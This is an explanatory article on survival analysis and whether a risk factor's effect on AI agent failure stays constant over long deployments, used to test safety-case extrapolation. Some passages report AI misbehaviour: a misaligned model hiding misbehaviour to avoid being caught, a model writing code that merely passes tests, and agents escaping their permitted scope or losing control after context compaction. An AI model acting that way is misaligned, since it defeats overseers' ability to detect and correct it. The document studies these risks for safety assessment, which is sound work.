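# Whether a risk factor's influence on AI failure stays constant across long deployments

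## What it means for a risk factor's effect to stay constant

Survival analysis is the statistical study of how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Researchers now also apply it to AI systems, where the event may be a wrong answer or a broken commitment. One of its most common assumptions, called proportional hazards, is that a risk factor multiplies the chance of failure by the same number at every moment. People who assess the safety of AI systems often rely on this assumption without naming it when they measure how much a factor raises the failure rate in a short test, then apply the same multiplier to a deployment many times longer.

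Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a many-step task on its own, fails with probability 0.001 at each step. A risk factor, such as a search tool that returns unreliable results, triples that to 0.003. A developer tests agents with and without the faulty tool for 50 steps. 13.9% of the exposed runs fail, against 4.9% of the others, and the developer correctly concludes that the ratio of the per-step failure probabilities is 3. The deployment will last 500 steps, by the end of which 39.4% of unexposed runs will have failed. The percentage for exposed runs depends on whether the ratio stays at 3 after step 50.

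| Ratio during steps 1–50 | Ratio during steps 51–500 | Exposed runs that have failed by step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 77.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 45.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 94.3% |

All of these futures are plausible. The agent might learn to distrust the tool, or bad results might pile up in its working notes and mislead it more and more. Since the first 50 steps are identical in every row, a bigger test of the same length would not help the developer tell which one to expect.

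The step counts are realistic. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) draws on 2,518 agent runs. The runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench (repairing software), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work) and 10 on BixBench (biological data analysis), with a maximum of about 200. A 500-step deployment would be much longer than any of these runs.

The same problem occurs in medical trials. Gregory, Bolland and colleagues (1997), in *Cautionary tales of survival analysis*, reanalyzed a completed breast cancer trial as it would have looked at different dates, and found that the apparent effect depended on the date of analysis. Owen and Abrams (2026), in *Meta-Analysis and Network Meta-Analysis of Time-to-Event Outcomes*, pooled 20 trials of chemotherapy for advanced stomach cancer. When they assumed a single ratio for all times, they estimated that chemotherapy multiplied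 the rate of progression or death by 0.78. When they let the ratio vary over time, it rose from 0.83 at half a year to 0.99 at three and a half years, which is almost no benefit. The late estimates are uncertain (the last has a 95% interval of 0.79 to 1.23), partly because median follow-up was only 1.2 years.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

A *run* is one continuous attempt or conversation by an AI system, made of steps or turns. Its *hazard* at step t, written h(t), is the probability that it fails at that step given that it has not failed before. If T is the step at which the run fails, then

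h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t).

The hazard at each step counts only runs that reach that step. In the example, about 860 of 1,000 exposed runs get past step 50, and the hazard at step 51 is the share of those 860 that fail there.

The *survival curve* S(t) gives the probability that a run is still free of failure after step t. To get that far, a run must come through every step in turn, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

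or S(t) = ∏(1 − h(u)) for u from 1 to t. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, use this formula for chatbots under pressure to abandon a correct answer. In the example, exposed runs survive the test with probability 0.997⁵⁰ = 0.861. If the ratio then rises to 6, their chance of surviving all 500 steps is 0.997⁵⁰ × 0.994⁴⁵⁰ = 0.057.

The *baseline hazard*, h₀(t), is the hazard over time when the risk factor is absent. The *hazard ratio* is the hazard with the factor divided by the hazard without it, at the same point in time. *Proportional hazards* means that this ratio is the same at every point. The usual way to write it comes from Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*:

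h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βz),

where z is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if not, and β is the logarithm of the hazard ratio (about 1.10 for a ratio of 3). The baseline may take any shape at all; only β has to stay put. In the same paper Cox also gave a version without that restriction, in which a further term exp(β₂t) makes the ratio grow or shrink with time. Setting β₂ to −0.0022 in the example takes the ratio smoothly from 3 at the start to 1 at step 500. At step 50 it would still be 2.7, a decline that a modest test could easily miss, yet about 60% of exposed runs would fail by step 500 instead of 77.7%.

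A run is *censored* if it ends, or someone stops it, before it fails, so we know only that its failure time is later. The 86% of exposed runs that survive the 50-step test are all censored at step 50. Standard methods handle censored runs correctly, but they rely on what Cox called a "rather strong assumption", that the censoring gives no information about when the run would have failed except that it would have been later. A fixed cutoff satisfies this assumption, but a human supervisor violates it by stopping runs that look as if they are about to go wrong.

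Analysts also have to decide what counts as the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a close reading of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs from one collection, the fault came before the step that human labelers had marked as decisive. Counting the first fault instead of the decisive step would therefore change the failure time for many runs, and could change the hazard ratio. These data can't be used to estimate hazards because they cover only failed runs, and a hazard also depends on the runs that reached the same point and continued.

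### A changing baseline, a changing factor and a changing effect

An agent's risk can change during a run even if a risk factor's effect stays constant, for example because the baseline hazard changes. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested eight language models on a version of the Stanford marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting for two. Across 84,540 runs, 6.2% of agents gave in at the first step, while the hazard averaged about 0.7% over the next 19. The shape of the hazard also differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had one early and one late peak.

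None of this shows whether any factor's effect changed. Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a regression with a separate term for each step, which captures the moving baseline, but only one coefficient per factor. For instance, telling an agent to play a child multiplied its odds of giving in by 8.65 compared with playing an adult. The analysts assumed this figure was constant by including no term that would let it differ between step 1 and step 15.

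Risk can also change because the factor's level changes. Such a factor is *time-varying*, and context length, the amount of text an agent has accumulated, is the obvious example. If each extra thousand tokens (word fragments) raises the hazard by the same percentage throughout the run, the risk rises as the context grows, but the effect of context length stays the same. Li and colleagues studied a less predictable time-varying factor, which they call prompt-to-prompt drift: how much the user's prompt differs in meaning from the previous one. They measured it at every turn in conversations that began with a question the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight prompts designed to make it change its answer.

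A *time-varying effect* is a hazard ratio that changes during a run even when the factor's level does not. Li and colleagues found signs of one when they ran a standard test of proportionality on their Cox model. Prompt-to-prompt drift clearly failed the test, while prompt length and most indicators of subject and difficulty passed. The same size of jump in the user's wording apparently had a different hazard ratio on different turns. Of the patterns described so far, only this one bears directly on whether a hazard ratio from a short test will hold later.

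Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, put the difference into two equations, which in the notation used above are:

- time-varying factor: h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β X(t))
- time-varying effect: h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β(t) X)

In the first, the time dependence sits in the factor X; in the second, it sits in the coefficient β.

Published work often confuses a constant risk with a constant effect on risk. Li and colleagues conclude that the risk of failure is "non-constant" and present this as a limitation of proportional hazards models. But a Cox model allows non-constant risk, since its baseline can rise and fall. Their evidence against proportionality is the failed test. The same confusion appears in the statistics literature. *Functional varying-coefficient Cox model and its application* describes the Cox model as assuming that "the hazard remains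 constant over time", but its example, a drug that halves the chance of disease, illustrates a constant ratio.

The distinction can also be hard to see in the data. Therneau and colleagues give an example from a cancer trial in veterans, where doctors scored each patient's general condition at entry. Early on, patients a quarter of the way up the range of scores had about 5.7 times the hazard of those three quarters of the way up. By day 200 the ratio was close to 1. One explanation they offer for this apparent time-varying effect is that, in such an acute illness, a score more than six months old no longer describes the patient. The early deaths of the sickest patients may also have contributed. The same could happen with agents. If an evaluator rates users' instructions as clear or vague only at launch, and users clarify vague instructions as they go, the measured effect of vagueness will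 fade even if vagueness is still just as harmful whenever it occurs.

### Which clock

A *clock* is the unit in which an analyst counts time. For an AI agent, it could be steps, tokens, calendar days, or the minutes a human would need for the same work. Engineers have long faced the same choice. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, note that an aircraft's use can reasonably be measured by age, flight hours or number of landings, and that there may be no single right scale.

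Proportional hazards stay proportional under any change of time scale that applies equally to all runs. The lecture notes *Modeling of Survival Data* state that if a failure time T has proportional hazards, so does any increasing function of T, with the same multiplier. In continuous time, a constant hazard ratio ψ means that the exposed survival curve is the unexposed curve raised to the power ψ. Changing the time scale moves both curves along the time axis in the same way, so this relation still holds at every point. Cox adds the proviso that the factors must not themselves be functions of time. Merging discrete steps changes the ratio slightly, but the ratio stays constant across blocks. In blocks of 50 steps, the hazards in the worked example are 13.9% and 4.9%, a ratio of 2.9 in every block.

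A *baseline* hazard that is constant per step, however, may not be constant per token. If all agents write 1,000 tokens per step early in a run and 4,000 later, a steady hazard of 0.001 per step amounts to one failure per million tokens early and one per four million later. Finkelstein (2004), in *Alternative time scales for systems with random usage*, showed that irregular use can similarly change the shape of a machine's failure rate.

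Trouble starts when the risk factor itself alters the relation between clocks. Suppose that the baseline hazard is 0.01 for the first 10 steps and 0.001 afterwards, and that the faulty tool triples it throughout. On the step clock the hazards are exactly proportional. But suppose the tool's long, messy output also doubles the length of each step, from 1,000 tokens to 2,000. On the token clock the exposed runs then stay in the dangerous opening phase for twice as long:

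| Tokens so far | Failures per million tokens, unexposed | Failures per million tokens, exposed | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Over 20,000 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the same runs, the ratio stays at 3 on one clock and varies tenfold on the other. With a flat baseline, the ratio on the second clock would also have been constant, but at 1.5 instead of 3. These numbers are invented, but the choice of clock matters in epidemiology too. In *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis*, Chalise, Chicken and McGee (2015) fitted Cox models to the same data, first with time since enrollment as the clock and then with the patient's age, and found that the results can differ. A claim that a factor has a constant effect on an AI agent is incomplete unless it specifies the clock.

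### Ratios and differences

A claim that the effect is constant also has to say whether it means the hazard ratio or the hazard difference. Suppose the baseline hazard in the worked example rises from 0.001 to 0.01 late in the run. If the ratio stays at 3, the exposed hazard rises to 0.03, and the extra risk per step grows tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02. If the extra risk stays at 0.002, the exposed hazard rises to 0.012, and the ratio drops to 1.2. Unless the baseline is flat, a factor that has any effect cannot be constant on both scales. The factor's mechanism can suggest which scale to use. A tool that crashes occasionally, whatever the agent is doing, adds a fixed amount of risk, while a factor that makes the agent worse at handling every difficulty is more likely to multiply the risk.

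Baselines that differ between settings cause the same divergence. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, construct a trial in which a treatment halves the hazard in two groups of patients. It raises five-year survival by 5.8 percentage points in the group with a yearly baseline hazard of 2.5%, and by 14.9 points in the group with a baseline of 7.5%. A developer who applies a hazard ratio from an easy test environment to a harder deployment should expect a similar jump in the number of extra failures, even if the ratio is exactly the same in both.

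The hazard ratio also differs from the ratio of total failures. In the worked example, when the hazard ratio stays at 3 throughout, exposed runs are 2.9 times as likely as unexposed ones to have failed by step 50, but only about twice as likely by step 500 (77.7% against 39.4%). This ratio falls even though the factor's effect is constant, because the share of exposed runs that have failed cannot exceed 100% while the unexposed share keeps rising. A narrowing relative gap between cumulative failure rates at two run lengths is therefore not enough to show that the effect is fading.

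Studies that count time in steps often assume instead that the odds ratio is constant, where the odds are the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. Cox proposed this form for discrete time, and Bogdanov and colleagues used it. The odds ratio is close to the hazard ratio when hazards are low, but the two differ more as hazards rise. With an odds ratio of 8.65, the hazard ratio is 8.6 at a reference hazard of 0.1% but only 5.9 at 6%.

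## How safety arguments extrapolate from short tests to long deployments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The evidence usually comes from tests much shorter than the deployment, so the argument must include a reason to expect later behavior to resemble earlier behavior. AI developers mostly assume that the failure rate itself, or the system's behavior in general, stays about the same. This is a stronger assumption than a constant hazard ratio. If the failure rate is constant both with and without a risk factor, the hazard ratio must also be constant, but the ratio can stay constant while both rates change.

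### Constant failure rates in engineering

The assumption that the risk of failure stays constant over time has a long history in reliability engineering. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers control programs that process 10 to 100 inputs a second. If every input has the same probability p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With K inputs per hour and a small p, the chance of failure within t hours is very close to 1 − exp(−Kpt), which is the exponential model. Under this model, a system that has run for a year is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one.

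Hardware engineers know that a component's hazard is constant for only part of its life. In the textbook bathtub curve, the hazard starts high as manufacturing defects appear, drops to a long flat stretch, and rises again as parts wear out. The exponential model describes the flat stretch. Manufacturers can keep the parts in use within that stretch by running new ones for a while before shipping them and replacing old ones before they wear out.

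Unlike a pump, software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start, but its hazard may still change as it runs. Butler and Finelli allow for a flaw that corrupts a program's internal state and so affects later outputs. An AI agent's accumulated context is a very large internal state of this kind. The early and late peaks in the marshmallow experiment suggest that an agent's hazard could follow either side of a bathtub curve, falling early in a deployment or rising late in it.

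Even if the failure rate is constant, the amount of testing required can be impractical. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing more copies for less time is valid only because, under the exponential model, an hour on a new copy is equivalent to an hour on an old one. In a footnote, they add that a failure rate that varied over time would require even more testing. Testers would have to put the system into a random state typical of each point in the mission and feed it inputs from there.

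### What a failure-free test can show

Suppose an agent completes 50,000 test steps without a failure. If its hazard is a constant p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^50,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50,000) ≈ 3/50,000 = 0.00006.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hazard of 0.00006 per step allows a 26% chance of failure over a deployment of 5,000 steps. Bounding that chance at 1% would take about 1.5 million failure-free test steps.

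A thousand runs of 50 steps and fifty runs of 1,000 steps both total 50,000 steps, and the formula gives them the same bound. But the thousand short runs contain no information about step 51 onward. If the hazard were 0.00006 up to step 50 and ten times that afterwards, a 5,000-step deployment would fail with probability 95%, but the short runs would look the same as if the hazard had stayed constant. The fifty longer runs would probably reveal this increase, but they leave steps 1,001 to 5,000 untested.

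Ten runs of 5,000 steps also total 50,000 steps. If all ten finish without failure, the upper limit on the chance that a run fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26% again. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the deployment, but it assumes nothing about how the hazard changes over a run. Assuming a constant hazard therefore saves a developer a lot of time, because the steps can be split into short runs and tested in parallel, but it doesn't reduce the total number of steps needed.

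If neither the runs exposed to a risk factor nor the unexposed runs fail, a test provides no estimate of the factor's hazard ratio. Evaluators can provoke failures with harder tasks and measure the ratio on those, but they then have to assume that it also holds for easier tasks and later steps.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached failure-free testing from a Bayesian direction. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no prior knowledge of what it was. After a failure-free time t₀, the probability of surviving a further time t is then

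t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. The agent that completed 50,000 steps without failing has a 9% chance of failing in the next 5,000. This is lower than 26% because it averages over all the failure rates that fit the record, while the 26% assumes a rate near the top of the plausible range.

Littlewood and Strigini also insisted that test conditions have to resemble those in actual use. They described the prediction methods of their day as sophisticated extrapolation, and noted that nobody could measure the "stress" an environment puts on software well enough to carry a result from one environment to another. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time again. Developers who retrain a model after every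 failure face much the same problem.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at its strictest safety level, but also recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after two decades and stood by their basic message, but denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment could be trusted.

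### Arguments from earlier models

When testing can't settle the matter, engineers often argue that a product is "proven in use", meaning that the same or similar products have a good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%. Even that figure depends on the new product belonging to the same population as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between pieces of software.

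Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes this type of argument about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Organizations had used its predecessors widely, including for high-stakes work, without warning signs that the models were consistently pursuing harmful goals. Since Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in training and capability, Anthropic considered such goals very unlikely in the new model too. The company added that this is "not a fully general form of argument", because it requires experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable, and good visibility into how people have used that model.

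In an appendix, Anthropic supports extrapolating from tests to deployment by reporting that its earlier models showed no major difference in safety-related behavior whether the company was testing them, its staff were using them widely, or outside customers were relying on them for everyday or high-stakes work. The company bases this claim on monitoring and user reports. It adds that problems seen in deployment, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 writing code that merely satisfied particular tests, had generally appeared in testing first.

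This is evidence for constancy, but it compares settings, and each setting mixes runs of many lengths. If few runs in any setting went past step 500, a hazard that climbed steeply after that point would barely affect the comparison. Anthropic's monitoring could support a more direct check. For over 90% of employees, an automated supervisor reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and each review covered all the actions in the run. Dividing the number of confirmed problems at each step by the number of runs that reached that step without one would give the hazard at that step.

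Anthropic also considers a misaligned model that avoids any noticeable misbehavior for many months after release because it can't risk being caught, which would make its clean record worthless as evidence of safety. Measured in calendar time, its hazard would stay close to zero throughout the observed period and then rise. The company thinks this is very unlikely for models at or below the frontier of the time, mainly because it would expect intermediate failures to reveal the problem.

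Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview relied less on the company's record. It gave the continuity argument "less overall weight" because the model was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors. This is the right response to Littlewood and Strigini's worry about similarity, although how much less weight to give the argument is a matter of judgment.

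Outside reviewers also rely on this kind of record. The evaluation organization METR (2025) objected in its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do considerable "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the evaluations revealing it. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models. Anthropic (2025) had left most evidence from Opus 4's own deployment out of the report so that the analysis could apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks, and it set conditions for extending the analysis to them.

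Frequent reassessment limits how far ahead in calendar time any of these arguments must extrapolate. The February report announced a new edition every three to six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the August edition raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. However, frequent reassessment does not limit how far an argument must extrapolate within a single long run.

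Writers on safety cases have also focused on change between models and over a system's life. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for "through-life consideration" of a system's capabilities, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all. The *Key Findings* of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that evaluates AI agents, recommend repeating evaluations at regular intervals to catch "silent degradation". This is good advice for detecting change over calendar time, but a 50-step test repeated every month still covers only the same 50 steps.

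### Evaluations with a fixed limit

Some safety cases depend on where a test stops. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines the "inability" argument, that a model is safe because it cannot cause a certain harm, such as a serious cyberattack. Here, the event of concern is the model's success. If an evaluator stops each attempt after a million tokens, the unsuccessful attempts are censored, because the model might have succeeded later. Whether the result also applies to an attacker who pays for ten million tokens depends on the hazard of success over the other nine million.

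Fixed limits are common in agent evaluations. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026. Among those that released step-by-step records and capped runs in turns or actions, the caps ranged from 15 to 150. Bouke's framework treats a run as a series of attempts, each of which can end in approved completion, a safe stop or an "escape", meaning an action with effects outside the permitted scope. Otherwise the run continues. If the escape hazard e and the total hazard of ending h are both constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

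F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

Solving for K gives the largest retry budget that keeps this probability at or below a chosen tolerance ε, provided ε is smaller than e/h:

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

Suppose a developer measures e = 0.001 and h = 0.01 in runs capped at 10 attempts and will accept a 2% chance of escape. The formula allows 22 attempts. But if agents acted less cautiously when given more attempts, so that e doubled to 0.002 while the rates of completion and safe stopping stayed the same, 22 attempts would carry a 3.9% risk and the limit would be 10. Bouke therefore warns that a safe budget calculated from constant hazards does not carry over to a different budget without a model of how the hazards change with the budget.

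If an agent knows its step budget, short tests may be a worse guide to long deployments than the failure-free arithmetic suggests. An agent that knows it has 50 steps may hurry or cut corners at step 45, while an agent with 500 steps has no reason to at that point. The first 50 steps of a long run may then differ from a 50-step test, and the test would be misleading even about the steps it covers. Ninety of the 102 evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its budget.

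None of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit published everything needed to estimate the full process attempt by attempt. Seventy-nine did not separate runs that ran out of budget from runs that failed, so unfinished runs count as failures and the failure rate depends partly on the budget cap. Bouke's own model determined which fields the audit looked for, and two independent readings of the same evaluations agreed only moderately on several questions. Still, no evaluation met every condition, even when Bouke resolved all the doubtful answers in its favor.

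Long runs can also involve hazards that don't arise in short ones. When agents run out of context, they often compress older text into a summary, which is called compaction. Bouke cites an experiment, *The Missing Boundary*, in which agents lost control in 87% of runs when compaction dropped the limits on what they were allowed to do. This loss is a time-varying factor that can't occur in a run that ends before its first compaction.

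### When constancy is a reasonable assumption

A single hazard ratio is easy to state and compare, and a short test often can't support anything more detailed. In the faulty-tool example, 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed runs of 50 steps would place the ratio between roughly 2.2 and 4.2. The developer could detect a change between the first 25 steps and the last 25 only if the estimated ratio shifted by a factor of about 1.9. A constant ratio is therefore a sensible summary of steps 1 to 50, but its simplicity is no reason to expect the same ratio at step 400.

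Even in a long test, few runs may last long enough to be informative. If the ratio stays at 3, only 26% of exposed runs are still free of failure after 450 steps. Estimates based on those surviving runs alone are noisy, and combining them with data from the early steps will usually improve them if the true change in the ratio is small compared with the noise. This works only when there are some late data to compare with the early data, because otherwise the late estimate is just the early estimate.

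If an agent starts every task afresh, a deployment of ten 50-step tasks repeats the tested stretch ten times and never goes past step 50. Each exposed task has the 13.9% chance of failure seen in the test, so the chance of at least one failure in ten tasks is about 78%, however much the hazard ratio may vary within a task. Littlewood and Strigini similarly suggest stating the reliability of flight controls per flight instead of per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at takeoff and landing. The argument requires a complete reset between tasks. The effects of one task carry into the next through saved memories, notes, half-finished code and shared workspaces that other agents can write to.

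If a harmful factor's effect fades, as when a faulty tool stops doing harm after step 50, assuming that the effect stays constant overstates the danger. That error is conservative and acceptable for many safety decisions. But if a safeguard's effect fades, the same assumption understates the danger. Suppose a reminder of the rules at the start of a run cuts the hazard from 0.003 to 0.001 per step. A developer who assumes constant protection will predict that 39.4% of runs fail by step 500. If the reminder stops working after step 50, 75.4% will fail.

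## Statistical methods for effects that change over time

Developers can measure whether a faulty tool or a safeguard keeps its effect over time if their test runs are long enough. Most of the methods build on the Cox model, so this section begins with how that model uses the data and what it estimates when its main assumption is false.

### What a single hazard ratio averages

For one factor x, the Cox model is

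h(t|x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

Cox's method estimates β without estimating the baseline h₀. From each failure it takes one piece of information: which of the runs still going was the one that failed. If exactly one run fails at step t, the probability that it is run i is that run's share of the total hazard:

h₀(t) exp(βxᵢ) / Σ h₀(t) exp(βxⱼ) = exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ).

The sum covers the *risk set*, meaning every run that has reached step t without failing. The baseline appears in every term, so it cancels. The product of these probabilities over all failures is the *partial likelihood*, and the estimate of β is the value that makes it largest. Several agent runs often fail at the same step, in which case software uses an approximation. *Variables with time-varying effects and the Cox model* (Bellera, MacGrogan and colleagues, 2010) points out that only the order of the failures matters.

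If the true ratio changes during a run, the model still returns a single number. Its logarithm is the average of the log hazard ratio over the observed failure times, according to *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models*. Suppose that the faulty tool from the earlier example triples a baseline hazard of 0.001 up to step 50 and has no effect afterwards. With a very large number of runs, half of them exposed, the Cox estimate would depend on the length of the test:

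| Length of test (steps) | Hazard ratio from the Cox model |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 1.25 |

The true ratio does not equal 2.0, 1.5 or 1.25 at any step. *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (2026) describes the Cox ratio as a cumulative quantity covering the whole follow-up period and distinguishes it from the local ratio at a given moment.

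Censoring before the end of the test also shifts the average. Gorfine and Nevo (2026), in *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, consider two studies with the same baseline hazard and the same changing effect. If the studies lose participants at different rates over time, their Cox estimates converge to different values, and neither value applies to the other study. Stensrud and Hernán (2020), in *Why Test for Proportional Hazards?*, simulated trials of 50,000 patients each. In one trial, the Cox hazard ratio was 0.51 with complete follow-up and 0.62 after random censoring hid about a fifth of the events. The treatment's estimated effect on three-year survival was 3.6 percentage points in both cases.

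Opposite effects at different times can also cancel out in a single hazard ratio. Dickman (2024), in *On the proportional hazards assumption in Cox regression*, uses the example of the Dutch Gastric Cancer Trial, which compared limited with extended removal of lymph nodes. The extended operation caused more deaths soon after surgery, and the two survival curves crossed after 53 months, but the Cox hazard ratio was 0.97, close to the value of 1 that indicates no difference.

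One remedy is to fix the weights in advance. *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* describes an average hazard ratio with fixed weights, whose long-run value does not depend on censoring. This ratio makes two tests with the same cutoff comparable, but it still summarizes the whole period in one number.

A Cox model can assign a constant effect to a factor whose level changes during a run. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web while answering medical exam questions and sometimes find the answer key. The event in their model is the agent's first correct answer, and the factor switches from 0 to 1 when the agent retrieves the key. Retrieving the key multiplied the hazard of a correct answer by 2.2 to 8.9, depending on the benchmark. The model assumes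 that this multiplier is the same on turn 3 as on turn 15, and the same one turn after retrieval as five turns after. The second assumption is doubtful because some websites listed the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two before it corrected itself.

### Detecting a change

Analysts often skip the check for proportional hazards. Bellera and colleagues cite a review of clinical trials in which only one of 64 papers using a Cox model mentioned the check. The most common check relies on *Schoenfeld residuals*. At each failure, the residual is the factor value of the run that failed minus the expected value under the fitted model.

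In a hypothetical test of six runs, three are exposed to a faulty tool and three are not. The exposed runs fail at steps 3 and 8, the unexposed runs fail at steps 20 and 35, and one run of each type is still going when the test ends at step 50. The partial likelihood is largest at a hazard ratio of 1.73. At step 8, two exposed runs and three unexposed runs are at risk. Each exposed run counts 1.73 times as much as an unexposed one, so with exposure coded as 1 and no exposure as 0, the expected value for the run that fails is (2 × 1.73) / (2 × 1.73 + 3) = 0.54. The run that failed was exposed, so the residual is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46.

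| Step | Exposed at risk | Unexposed at risk | x of failed run | Expected x | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | +0.37 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.54 | +0.46 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 35 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |

The residuals always add up to zero. If the hazard ratio is constant, they show no trend over time. Here they are positive early and negative late, which suggests that the ratio falls. With more data, an analyst can rescale the residuals and draw a smooth curve through them to estimate the log hazard ratio at each point in time.

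The Grambsch–Therneau test measures the trend. Metzger (2023), in *Implementation Matters*, gives the traditional formula, which for a single factor reduces to

T = d × V × [Σ rₖ(gₖ − ḡ)]² / Σ(gₖ − ḡ)²,

where d is the number of failures, V is the estimated variance of β, rₖ is the residual at the k-th failure, and gₖ is a function of time that the analyst chooses, such as the step number, its logarithm or the rank of the failure. A value of T above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the six runs, with ranks 1 to 4 as g, d = 4 and V = 1.04, T comes to 2.3 and the p-value to 0.13. The test does not reject proportional hazards, even though both exposed failures came before either unexposed one. Four failures are simply too few.

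For this reason, a non-significant result is weak evidence that an effect is constant, though authors often treat it as strong evidence. *Multicenter evaluation of prognostic nutritional index and systemic immune-inflammation index*, a study of critically ill patients, reports a p-value of 0.358 and concludes that the effect on mortality "remained constant throughout the follow-up period". The p-value shows only that the data are compatible with a constant effect, and they may be equally compatible with one that halves. The test also checks only for a trend in the chosen function of time, so it can miss an effect that rises and then falls back, because the slope can stay near zero. Dickman notes that no test covers every type of departure from a constant effect.

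*Analysis of survival data with non-proportional hazards* (2020) warns that in very large samples, such as registry studies, the test can instead flag departures too small to matter. The results also depend on the software. Since version 3.0-10, R's survival package has used an exact calculation, while Stata and Python's lifelines use an approximation. In Metzger's simulations, the exact version gave far too many false alarms when factors were correlated, even at a moderate correlation of 0.35. The approximation did not, but it sometimes missed real changes, and it can also raise false alarms when the model is wrong in other ways. Context length and the number of tool calls usually rise together in an agent's run, so an analyst who includes both in a model should know which version the software uses.

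*Log-minus-log plots* offer a visual check of proportional hazards. When hazards are proportional, the hazard ratio equals the ratio of the log survival probabilities with and without the factor, as *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (2018) explains. The vertical gap between the two groups' curves of log(−log S(t)) is then the log hazard ratio, and it stays constant. For the tool that stops doing harm after step 50, the gap is 1.10 up to that point, 0.69 at step 100 and 0.18 at step 500. The gap shrinks slowly because the plot compares hazards accumulated since the start. At step 100 it still corresponds to a ratio of 2, although the tool has been harmless for 50 steps. Bellera and colleagues add that the curves are rarely exactly parallel in practice, and that there is no rule for how close to parallel is close enough.

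### Estimating the change

Tests of proportionality show only whether there is evidence that a risk factor's effect changes over time, but a safety argument requires an estimate of how large the effect is late in a run. Several methods either provide this estimate or do not assume a constant hazard ratio.

| Method | What it assumes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model with β(t) = β₁ + β₂ log t | The log hazard ratio is a straight line in log time | A hazard ratio for any step |
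| Piecewise ratios | The ratio is constant within each interval | One hazard ratio per interval |
| Landmark analysis | The ratio is constant from the landmark to the end of the chosen window | A hazard ratio among runs still going at the landmark |
| Discrete-time logistic regression with a factor-by-step term | The log odds ratio follows a chosen function of the step number | An odds ratio for each step |
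| Aalen's additive model | The factor adds to the hazard instead of multiplying it | The extra hazard accumulated by each step |
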